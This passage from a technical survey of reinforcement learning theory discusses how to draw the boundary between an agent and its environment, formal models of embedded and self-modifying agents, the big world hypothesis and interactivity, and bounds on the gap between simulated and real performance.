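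For individuality, Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of what the person acts and perceives with. In her essay *What is an agent?* (2020), Anna Harutyunyan also accepts a boundary on either side of the stick. Jiang's work gives an example from reinforcement learning, where a designer can count a whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers. One can object that these examples only involve choosing which thing to describe. A person weighs less without the stick, but that does not make weight a matter of choice. Abel and colleagues expect this objection and answer that their case does not rest on individuality alone, so the argument must depend on the other conditions.

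The source of an action is sometimes obvious, as when an operator swings a wrecking ball or a bird flaps its wings. A general test needs a causal model, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *Discovering Agents* that the answer depends on which variables the model contains. If a model leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, their method labels the effects as decisions. It could therefore label the ball's swing as a decision if the model left out the operator. Adding the operator would fix this, but no model contains every variable, and Kenton and colleagues themselves describe a choice of variables as a frame.

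Goals are harder to pin down, because every system with outputs behaves as if it had one. A rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has the same problem. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero fits anything a system does. Researchers therefore add a principle for choosing among reward functions, such as a preference for simple ones. An experimenter can also narrow the choice by intervening. When a window is opened, a working thermostat runs the heater for longer, while the output of a broken one may never change. But a reward of zero fits both devices in every experiment, so some principle has to exclude it.

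On adaptivity, Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat switches the heater on when the room gets cold, but its switching rule never changes, so it counts as adaptive only if a change in output is enough. The same is true of a policy frozen after training. The ambiguity disappears once we say what the system adapts to. We can check, for example, that the thermostat adapts to the room's temperature but not to a rewired heater.

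| Condition | Thermostat | Person with a stick |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The box on the wall, or the box and the heater | The person, or the person and the stick |
| Source of action | The switching starts in the box if the model omits the room's temperature, and outside it otherwise | The blow starts in the stick if the model omits the hand, and in the person otherwise |
| Goal | Keeping the room at 20 degrees, or none if a goal requires beliefs | Finding the kerb |
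| Adaptivity | Yes if a change of output counts, no if only a change of rule counts | Yes in both cases, since a person can also learn a new way to use the stick |

Some verdicts about agency depend on the frame much less than others. Whether the thermostat counts as an agent varies with the frame, but the person counts as one under any reasonable frame, with or without the stick. The stick alone counts only if the model omits the hand and the observer is generous in attributing goals.

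### Whether any frame will do

Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame arbitrary, but their argument shows only that agency is relative. Speed is relative too, yet a driver has good reason to measure it against the road rather than the sun. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, do not formally define a frame, and leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible.

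One principle they consider is predictive power. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed taking the "intentional stance" towards a system, treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, when this predicts its behaviour better than physical laws do. This favours some frames, but which ones can depend on who is predicting. A guest predicts a thermostat well by assuming it aims for 20 degrees, while an engineer with the wiring diagram gains little from the assumption. A goal can also fit a system by accident. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow, but it would have sat there just the same if the pipe had been wider.

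Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the other way with probability 0.25, and there is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right wins the cheese with probability

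$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenters now usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will switch to going left. This response makes the mouse an agent.

A further experiment identifies the mouse's goal. If the experimenters make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments of this kind correctly identify decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenters make.

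A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, a frozen policy is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. For the parcel robot, the boundary therefore includes the training run as well as the policy file.

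The definition can allow several boundaries while excluding others. In an actor-critic system, a critic estimates the reward of each action and an actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues accept a description with two agents, in which the actor maximises the critic's estimate and the critic minimises its own error. They also accept a coarser description with a single agent that maximises reward. But they reject a description in which only the critic is an agent, because it would wrongly imply that the system is not trying to influence the reward. This is the best evidence that the choice of boundary is not arbitrary, because a badly drawn boundary leads to a false prediction about what the system will try to control.

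The method does not always separate agents we would want to keep apart. When a person and a robot share a goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope later work will distinguish such agents.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) constrains the frame differently. It assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine and requires the beliefs to change according to Bayes' theorem. Suppose a state stands for a 50 per cent belief that the belt has jammed, and a sensor reports no movement. If that report has probability 0.9 when the belt is jammed and 0.3 when it is not, the belief should rise to $0.45/(0.45 + 0.15)$, or 75 per cent. The machine must then move to a state that stands for 75 per cent, or the interpretation fails. The machine must also choose actions optimal for its beliefs and its supposed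 goal.

These requirements rule out many interpretations, but every machine has a trivial one that meets them, in which the hidden world has only one possible state and the reward is always zero. Biehl and Virgo also start from a machine with given inputs and outputs, so somebody has to draw its boundary first.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. Once we know the blanket's values, the outside gives no further information about the inside:

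$$p(\text{inside}, \text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}) = p(\text{inside} \mid \text{blanket})\; p(\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}).$$

Some researchers use Markov blankets to mark the physical limits of organisms and minds, which could make the boundary a fact about the world, like a cell's membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), object that this confuses two ideas. The original idea, which they call a "Pearl blanket" after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for inference in a statistical model. A "Friston blanket", named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment.

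When the person in Bohr's example hits a kerb with their stick, the contact causes pressure at the tip, then pressure on the palm, a signal in a nerve and finally activity in the brain. If signals travel only inwards, each link separates everything before it from everything after it. The tip, the palm and the nerve are therefore all Markov blankets, and the mathematics cannot determine whether the stick is part of the person. Choosing among them requires a further criterion, such as what the person can control or what we want to predict.

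### Memory kept outside the agent

The same problem arises for memory. In a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does what Inga's memory does. Critics reply that using an object, however closely, does not make it part of the user. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) describes how some later defenders of Clark and Chalmers's view stopped claiming that the notebook works like a memory and argued instead that the person and the notebook complement each other.

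*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, by Martin, Mince and colleagues, makes the idea measurable in experiments. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a different observation came earlier. Suppose a reader folds the corner of a page whenever she stops reading. If she finds a folded page, she knows that she once saw that page unfolded, without having to remember it.

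Their Artifact Reduction Theorem says that a history $H$ containing an artifact can lose one observation without becoming any less informative about what comes next. If $H'$ is the shortened history and $X$ is the next observation, then

$$I(X; H) = I(X; H'),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The proof splits the information in the full history into two parts:

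$$I(X; H) = I(X; H') + I(X; D \mid H').$$

The last term is what the deleted observation $D$ adds to the rest. The artifact is still in $H'$ and determines that observation, so the term is zero. This step requires the artifact to determine when the observation happened, but the definition requires only that the artifact determine that it happened at some point. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner with a small memory can use the artifact.

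To test this, the experiments had an agent find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid, with a reward of 1 for each arrival and 0 otherwise. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels, and in some runs the agent could also see a path drawn on the floor. The simplest agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels in view. Martin and colleagues measured capacity by the number of weights per action and ran every setting with 30 random seeds. The average total rewards were as follows.

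| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Agent's own fading trail visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

Agents with 16 weights that could see the shortest path earned more than three times as much reward as agents with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues say that an agent externalises memory when it performs as well as a larger agent of the same design that has no artifacts to observe. By this measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights per action.

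The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the number of weights equals the number of pixels the agent sees, so the smaller agents also have a narrower view. Second, the designers made the path, and it led to a goal the agent had not yet found. The path is more like a signpost than a memory, because it gave the agent information it had never had.

Deep Q-learning, which replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, avoids the problem with the view because networks of every size see the same pixels. The benefit of a visible path was much smaller for these networks. Two-layer networks with 32 units per layer averaged 4,442 with the shortest path in view, while three-layer networks of the same width averaged 4,179 without a path.

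Other markings helped too. Martin and colleagues found evidence of externalised memory in linear agents when the environment contained a random path, a path that veered away from the goal, or a set of geometric shapes. They conclude that the agents were doing more than following paths. But the shapes held no information about where an agent had been, so part of the benefit probably came from making the cells easier to tell apart.

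The fading trail is the fairest test of memory, because the agent's own movements produced it. Its result was statistically significant only for agents with 256 weights, which beat agents with 400 weights and no path. But without a path, agents with 400 weights did worse than agents with 256, so they were a weak baseline. At equal capacity, the trail raised the average from 6,842 to 7,599 (standard errors 452 and 284), which is weak evidence of an effect.

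A boundary drawn by function would put whatever serves as the agent's memory inside the agent. The experiments give this some support, since a path marked on the floor can make up for a smaller network. But they measure how much an agent benefits from its surroundings. Critics of Clark and Chalmers, and anyone who draws the boundary by physical location or by the limit of the agent's control, can accept the results and still call the path part of the environment.

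Harutyunyan and colleagues think that reward maximisation alone does not explain why agents organise their surroundings. Skilled Tetris players, for instance, rotate pieces on the screen although they could do it in their heads. Harutyunyan and colleagues propose a separate drive towards a good fit between agent and environment, but they have not tested it. In the grid, agents learned to use a path with only an ordinary reward for reaching the goal. They did not have to learn to make one, however, because the trail appeared automatically wherever they went.

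### Boundaries that shift during learning

*The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. The parcel robot at first chooses voltages and observes where its arm ends up. Once it can move the arm reliably, an engineer can treat "arm above the bin" as an action and plan with it. The arm is still part of the environment under Sutton and Barto's rule, and the new boundary depends on how much unreliability the engineer will tolerate.

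Other learners can change what lies across the boundary. Suppose a second arm works at the same belt, and the first arm can place a parcel only if the second keeps clear. If the second arm keeps clear 90 per cent of the time at first and 50 per cent after further training, the first arm's chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.5, although the belt and the arms work exactly as before. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, describes this by averaging over the other agent's actions $a_2$:

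$$P_e(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, \pi_2^e(a_2 \mid s).$$

Although the rules of the joint game, $P$, stay fixed, the first agent's transition probabilities $P_e$ change from one episode $e$ to the next because the other agent's policy $\pi_2^e$ changes. If that policy stays fixed within an episode, the first agent faces an ordinary MDP during that episode.

Malenfant uses this to bound how long a learned routine stays useful. A routine here is a sequence of steps that occurs in most successful episodes, such as finding a key before opening a door. If a fraction $p_0$ of episodes succeed at first, and the probabilities of whole episodes then shift by a total of $\varepsilon$, the share of successes that contain the sequence can fall by at most $\varepsilon/p_0$. For example, if half of all episodes succeed at first and the shift is 0.05, the share falls by at most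 0.1. Halving the other agent's learning rate roughly doubles the guaranteed lifetime. In a small corridor task that Malenfant could solve exactly, the actual lifetimes were almost perfectly inversely proportional to that learning rate.

When the other agent learns, the boundary around the first arm stays where it was and only the behaviour outside it changes, although Malenfant describes the boundary itself as moving. An engineer could remove this change by drawing the boundary around both arms, since the joint game has fixed rules. The enlarged agent would then need a single policy for both arms, which neither arm's program can supply on its own.

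## Agents stored and computed by their environment

An MDP leaves the policy out of the environment's state wherever an engineer draws the boundary around the parcel robot's arms, so nothing that happens on the belt can change the policy. Three formal models remove this separation by placing the agent's program in the environment, and in two of them the environment also runs the program.

### A program that the environment can rewrite

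In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring set out to define the most intelligent agent that could exist in the real world. Earlier definitions assumed that the agent's computer was outside the world. AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computation, would compute forever and never act if run on a real computer. Under Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", the best agent is the best program for a given computer with a fixed amount of time per step, but the definition assumes that nothing in the environment can damage that computer.

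Orseau and Ring embed the agent in two stages. They first move its program and memory into the environment, while a machine outside still runs the program. At each step the program outputs a candidate for its own successor, and the environment determines what actually runs next, which could be that candidate, a technician's upgrade or a corrupted file. No agent can do well in every environment, because for any program there is an environment that always gives a reward of 0 to that program and 1 to every other.

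In the second stage the environment runs the program too, so the program gets as much computing time as the environment happens to provide. The agent's history is now just a sequence $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$, where $\pi_t$ is the content of its part of the world at step $t$. The best agent is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \Big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\Big].$$

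Here $\rho$ is the probability that the environment turns the earlier contents $\pi_{<t}$ into $\pi_t$, $u$ is a score between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains all programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits, where $\tilde l$ is the length of the longest program the programmers are prepared to write. This limit applies only to the initial program, which may grow once it is running.

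The Bellman optimality equation takes a maximum at every step because the agent chooses again each time. Orseau and Ring's equation takes a single maximum, over the first program, and then sums over what the environment may do. Whoever writes the first program therefore does all the maximising. Orseau and Ring say that only these programmers exercise genuine choice, and that the programmers are also part of the environment.

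One of their examples uses Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are either live or dead. All cells update at once. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The designers fill in a small square of cells, and the score is 1 as long as a certain pattern in it, the agent's "heart", stays intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may hit the heart and destroy it.

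Suppose the designers don't know what surrounds the square. They estimate that a bare heart survives each step with probability 0.9 and a shielded one with probability 0.99. If the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, a heart with survival probability $s$ has value $0.1s/(1 - 0.9s)$. This is about 0.47 for the bare heart and 0.91 for the shielded one. The designers should choose the shield, although neither pattern contains the score or any record of this comparison.

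The boundary may not last beyond the first step, because the heart can drift away from its original cells and the agent's cells can mix with those around them. After that, $\pi_t$ is only the window of the grid that the score depends on, and the designers may make this window as large as the whole grid.

The equation also avoids a problem of self-reference, which is that an embedded agent changes the world by calculating the consequences of its actions. Orseau and Ring score every possible program and take the best, whether or not it reasons about itself. But this requires someone who knows $\rho$, in effect a model of the universe, and who can compare all the programs without computational limits. The equation gives real programmers, whose computers are also limited, a standard to aim at, but it replaces the idealised agent of older theories with an idealised designer. In *Formalizing Two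 Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares takes up the harder question of how an agent could use its senses to infer a universe that contains and computes it.

### Agents with replaceable parts

Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, stays closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, so that existing algorithms can run in the model. An agent consists of a brain (its learning rule and memory), a set of actions and a set of sensors. The transition function covers the agents as well as the state:

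$$T: (\text{state}, \text{agents}, \text{actions}) \mapsto (\text{next state}, \text{next agents}).$$

A state transition can add a camera, remove a gripper, rewrite a learning rule or delete an agent. At each step, an agent's brain chooses an action and updates itself, and then the environment may change the brain again. The system has the Markov property even while its agents learn, because its state includes everything they have learned.

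Miles tested Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach a goal. The algorithm kept a table of estimated values and usually took the action with the highest one, but acted at random a small fraction of the time to explore. One cell contained "whisky", which raised that fraction to 0.9. In an earlier version of the test, the effect wore off whenever the agent reached the goal, but Miles made it permanent because real environments do not reset. The agent could see the whisky, but plain Q-learning had no way to detect that drinking it would modify the agent, and the agent ended up moving mostly at random.

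Q-learning did better when Miles added "java", which lowered the fraction to 0.05. Whisky changes how the agent acts but leaves its table intact, so the agent learned to drink the java and then avoid the whisky. When Miles added "soap", which erases the table, Q-learning failed again because anything the agent had learned about the soap was erased too.

Miles's own algorithm, just-copy-it, makes a restricted copy of the agent and lets the copy try the modification first. If the copy earns more reward on average over a trial period, the agent accepts the modification. This usually worked, though in one run the agent drank the whisky because its copy had been lucky. The agent kept refusing a camera that would have let it see further, because the wider view made the table too large for the copy to fill in before the trial ended.

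In another test, agents sorted files on a simulated disk that also held three programs. One program gave the agent a faster sorting method, one removed its ability to sort, and one erased its table. A Q-learning agent that couldn't run programs did reasonably well with its slow method. A Q-learning agent that could run them lost its ability to sort and earned no reward. The just-copy-it agent ran the useful program and avoided the other two.

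A Q-learning agent learns what an action does by trying it, which is a poor method when one trial can do permanent damage. However, just-copy-it could copy itself and had sensors that warned it of modifications, advantages a real agent may not have. It would also accept any change whose harm appears only after the trial. Miles's model is only partly embedded, because brains and sensors are indivisible units and the reward arrives through a channel outside the world. An agent in this model can lose its memory, but it cannot damage the reward channel.

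### A region of a larger computation

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, by Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, starts with a world and then identifies agents within it. The world is a "universal-local environment", an endless collection of cells that each hold one of a few symbols. It is universal because it can carry out any computation from the right starting pattern, and local because every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life has both properties, since its patterns can form a universal computer and each cell depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. Lewandowski and colleagues use it to show that such environments exist, and do not suggest programming agents in it.

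Because the rule is local, every finite region $F$ has a boundary $b^k(F)$, the surrounding cells one must know to predict the region $k$ steps ahead. In the Game of Life, influences travel at most one cell per step. A 10-by-10 square therefore has a boundary of 44 cells for one step, 96 for two and 800 for ten.

An agent consists of input cells $X$, internal cells $\Theta$ and output cells $Y$. If $x$ and $\theta$ are the contents of the input and internal cells, then

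$$y = \pi(x; \theta), \qquad \theta' = u(x; \theta).$$

The first function is the policy. The second is the learning rule, which produces the next internal state. Suppose that for some $k$

$$b^k(\Theta) = X,$$

so that the input cells are exactly the cells that can affect the agent's interior over $k$ steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent is then equivalent to a policy with memory in a partially observable MDP, an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the full state. The state is the whole grid, the observations are the contents of $X$, and the actions are the contents of $Y$.

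The condition fails if anything changes the agent's interior without going through its inputs. If the parcel robot's input cells cover only its camera, for example, a technician who edits the policy file violates the condition, and $u$ no longer describes how the interior changes. An engineer can restore the condition by counting the technician's keyboard as an input, but then the edit is an observation, and its effect on the file is part of the robot's learning rule. Likewise, if a falling parcel crushes the computer, the parcel counts as the robot's last observation. The standard picture can thus describe an embedded agent, provided that everything able to alter the agent counts as something it observes.

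The agent's capacity is limited because its interior is finite. Ten cells with two possible symbols have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ configurations. If such an agent receives the same input over and over, it must return to an earlier configuration within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it cannot do something for the first time at step 2,000. (The paper writes the limit as $|\Theta|$, which in its notation is the number of cells, but the argument needs the number of configurations.)

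Any computer with finite memory has this limit, whether or not it is embedded. An embedded agent also always has less storage than its world, and the world may need several steps to compute one step of the agent. The proof shows that the agent cannot carry out some behaviours, but not that these include the useful ones. Sorting parcels, for example, may take very little memory.

### The big world hypothesis

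Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis, as summarised by the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023) for a talk by Javed, is that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the optimal value function or policy even with infinite data. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that the world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

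The last step needs a further assumption, because a small agent does not always benefit from continued learning. Suppose the parcel robot has room for 100 addresses out of a million, and every address is equally likely to come up next. Replacing one stored address with another gains nothing, so the robot may as well stop learning once its memory is full. But suppose the parcels arrive in runs of 100 from the same sender, and the robot can remember only one of the 1,000 senders. It recognises about 99 parcels in 100 if it remembers the latest sender, but only one in 1,000 if it always remembers the same one.

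Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, make this distinction formally. They limit the information that the agent's memory $U_t$ can hold about its history $H_t$:

$$I(H_t; U_t) \le c.$$

They point out that the best policy may still converge if all of the history is equally informative about the future. They therefore propose two requirements for big-world test environments. The best possible agent must never stop taking in new information, and the lowest achievable error must keep shrinking as capacity $c$ grows, in proportion to $1/c^k$ for some positive $k$. If $k = 1$, an agent with ten times the capacity can cut its error to a tenth. Many existing tests fail the second requirement because a large enough network gains little from more capacity.

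A world that is big for one agent may not stay big as agents grow. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a paper in economic theory, studies a series of problems in which complexity and memory both increase. If memory grows faster than complexity, the best achievable loss falls to zero. Otherwise, the decision-maker ends up ignoring almost all possible states of the world. A particular task can therefore be small even in an infinite grid, which is bigger than any agent in it.

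Lewandowski and colleagues object to a fixed limit such as $c$ because it is hard to measure and enforce, and because it holds back agents that could improve with more computing power. They want the limit to come from embedding alone, which requires an objective that no agent can finish, whatever its size.

### Interactivity

The objective they propose is interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity $K(x \mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$. If $b_t = (x_t, y_t)$ is the agent's input and output at time $t$, its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

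$$I_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1}).$$

The score is the amount by which knowing an agent's past behaviour shortens the description of its future behaviour. A robot that repeats one movement scores close to zero because its future is already simple to describe. A robot that flips coins also scores close to zero, since its past doesn't help predict the next flip. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but follows from what came before.

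Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the highest achievable interactivity grows roughly in proportion to the agent's capacity. Their proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates all of its behaviour, but their definition of behaviour includes the agent's inputs. An agent with almost no memory could receive a long random film, played in a loop, as its input. Its inputs would be complex and predictable from the past, so its interactivity would far exceed its capacity. The upper limit is guaranteed only if the agent's inputs come from its own actions.

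The claim that the agent must never stop learning has a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent stores a random string of $n$ bits and outputs it repeatedly. Its interactivity is about $n$, close to the most its memory allows, yet only its position in the string ever changes. The proof compares a working agent with one whose internal state is frozen, so even this change of position counts as learning.

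Algorithmic complexity is also uncomputable in general, so the working version replaces it with prediction errors. The agent has a value function that predicts its own future inputs and outputs instead of rewards. Interactivity becomes the total squared error of a frozen copy of this predictor minus that of a copy that keeps learning:

$$\hat I_T = \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\Big(\delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t-1}) - \delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t+k-1})\Big),$$

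where $\delta_{t+k}(\theta)$ is the prediction error with parameters $\theta$. For a simple illustration, let the predictor be a single guess at the next action. The guess starts at 0, and the learning copy moves halfway towards each action it sees.

| Next three actions | Squared error, frozen guess | Squared error, learning guess | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
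| 1, −1, 1 | 3 | 4.8 | −1.8 |

The agent does best with actions that are new to the predictor but easy to learn. If it keeps choosing 1, the predictor's guess approaches 1 and both errors and the score fall to zero, so the agent then has to do something else.

Unlike in the original definition, the frozen copy in this version has already learned from the past. This version measures how much further learning would help over the next few steps. The agent that replays a random string would score zero once its predictor had learned the string.

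If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and interactivity is zero by definition. The argument that the policy must also keep changing is weaker. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a fixed policy produces a regular sequence of actions, which the predictor could learn completely. But the sequence might be too complicated for a small predictor to learn, and then a predictor that kept learning could continue to predict better than one that had stopped, as the big world hypothesis would suggest.

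### A test without an outside environment

The experiment had no environment apart from the agent. At each step, the policy, a neural network, received its previous action and produced its next one. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor learned to forecast these actions. The researchers then ran the policy forward ten steps, calculated the interactivity and adjusted the policy to increase it.

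The experiments compared two kinds of policy network. A ReLU network, a common design, sets negative values to zero between its layers, which allows it to compute nonlinear functions. A deep linear network leaves out this step, so its layers together compute a single linear function, although it learns differently from a single layer. The deep linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave that the predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable pattern. Widening the linear network helped slightly, and adding layers helped a lot.

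Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse to loss of plasticity, the tendency of some networks to become worse at learning after long training. They also suggest that nonlinear networks may be less stable under this procedure. The training signal had to pass back through ten steps, which for the deepest networks, with four layers, is like training a network of 40 layers. The linear predictor may also have mattered, because it favours actions that a linear function can track. Testing a nonlinear predictor, or a training method that avoids the long chain of steps, would help to separate these explanations.

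The results are useful for comparing learning algorithms, because the task needs no data and becomes harder as the learner improves. They are weak evidence about embedded agents, because nothing in the experiment could read, damage or rewrite the policy, and no larger world surrounded the agent. The experiment also could not test whether agents in general need to keep learning, because the score is zero whenever the predictor stops learning.

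Interactivity would also be a strange goal for most machines. A parcel robot that sorts every parcel correctly but never varies its movements has almost no interactivity. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest using interactivity as a test, or as an extra reward that encourages exploration. They speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour at or below that level, including behaviour that maximises reward. One could check this by testing whether the algorithms that do best on the interactivity task also do best in changing environments with ordinary rewards.

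*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes a different objective for embedded agents, one that rewards improvements in the agent's predictions and penalizes the computation they require. Under this objective, the parcel robot could stop learning when nothing new on the belt justified the computation, and start again when the parcels changed.

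## Learning in a simulator instead of the real environment

An agent that is smaller than its world has to rely on an approximation of it. When engineers train a robot in a simulator, they build that approximation themselves. The parcel robot's simulated belt is never an exact copy of the real one, so a policy that scores well in the simulator may do badly on the real belt. The simulation lemma, a result from 2002, limits how far the two scores can differ.

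### The simulation lemma

Let $e_R$ be the largest error in the simulator's expected reward for any state and action. Let $e_P$ be the largest error in its transition probabilities, found by adding up the absolute differences over all next states. If the real arm drops a carton with probability 0.010 and the simulated arm with probability 0.005, the error is 0.005 for dropping plus 0.005 for holding on, or 0.01. When rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the real value $v_\pi$ of any policy and its simulated value $\hat v_\pi$ satisfy

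$$|v_\pi(s) - \hat v_\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{e_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, e_P\, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof starts from the Bellman equations for a fixed policy, $v = r + \gamma P v$ in the real environment and $\hat v = \hat r + \gamma \hat P \hat v$ in the simulator. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$v - \hat v = (r - \hat r) + \gamma (P - \hat P)\hat v + \gamma P (v - \hat v).$$

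The first term is at most $e_R$. In the second, the simulator has moved at most $e_P/2$ of the probability from some next states to others, and the values of two states differ by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The third term is at most $\gamma D$, where $D$ is the largest difference in value over all states. Therefore

$$D \le e_R + \frac{\gamma\, e_P\, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D,$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

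With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and errors of 0.01 in both the rewards and the transitions, values range from 0 to 100. The reward error contributes at most 1, and the transition error at most 49.5. The transition error can contribute more because a wrong transition can put the agent in a state worth up to 100 less, while a wrong reward changes the return by at most 0.01 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same errors contribute at most 0.1 and 0.45 on a scale of 10, so the simulator is far safer to use when the horizon is shorter.

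Reward errors that average out matter even less. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Training in Imagination* that reward noise with mean zero leaves a standard estimate of the policy gradient correct on average. They also prove that more simulated runs reduce the extra variance from the noise.

The lemma's derivation overcounts, as Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. It adds a fresh transition error at every step, and over a long run the errors add up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability that the real and simulated distributions have in common. After $t$ steps it is still at least $(1 - e_P/2)^t$. For $R_{\max} = 1$ this gives

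$$|v_\pi(s) - \hat v_\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e_R}{1-\gamma(1-e_P/2)},$$

which is 33.8 in the example instead of 50.5.

No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose the simulated arm earns 1 per step forever, while the real arm earns 0.99 and has a 0.005 probability of breaking down permanently at each step. The simulated value is 100 and the real one is 66.2. This fault is easy to overlook, because an engineer watching the real arm for 100 steps would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no breakdown.

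The lemma compares one policy in two worlds. Engineers also want to know the regret, which is how much they lose by using the simulator's best policy $\hat\pi$ instead of the truly best policy $\pi_*$. Since the simulator rates $\hat\pi$ at least as high as $\pi_*$,

$$v_{\pi_*} - v_{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \underbrace{(v_{\pi_*} - \hat v_{\pi_*})}_{\text{best policy underrated}} + \underbrace{(\hat v_{\hat\pi} - v_{\hat\pi})}_{\text{chosen policy overrated}}.$$

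The lemma bounds each bracketed term, so the regret is at most twice the lemma's bound, or 67.6 in the example. Doubling the older bound gives 101, which is uninformative because the regret can't exceed 100.

These are worst cases over all states and actions. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that averages the transition error over the states the policy visits in the real environment, so faults in other states don't affect it. But training changes which states the policy visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for simulators learned from data, in which the error also grows with the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

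### Why training finds the simulator's faults

Suppose cartons are either slippery or rough, with equal probability, and the engineers do not know which. A firm grip scores 10 on slippery cartons and 6 on rough ones, and a gentle grip scores the reverse, so either grip scores 8 on average. If the engineers build one simulator with a randomly chosen surface and train the arm in it, the arm learns the grip that suits that surface and scores 10. That is 2 more than the policy's expected score on the real cartons, even though the simulator's surface was an unbiased guess.

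Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call this the simulation optimisation bias in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. If $\hat J_n(\pi)$ is a policy's average return over $n$ randomly drawn simulators and $J(\pi)$ is its average over all of them, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\Big] - \max_\pi J(\pi) \;\ge\; 0.$$

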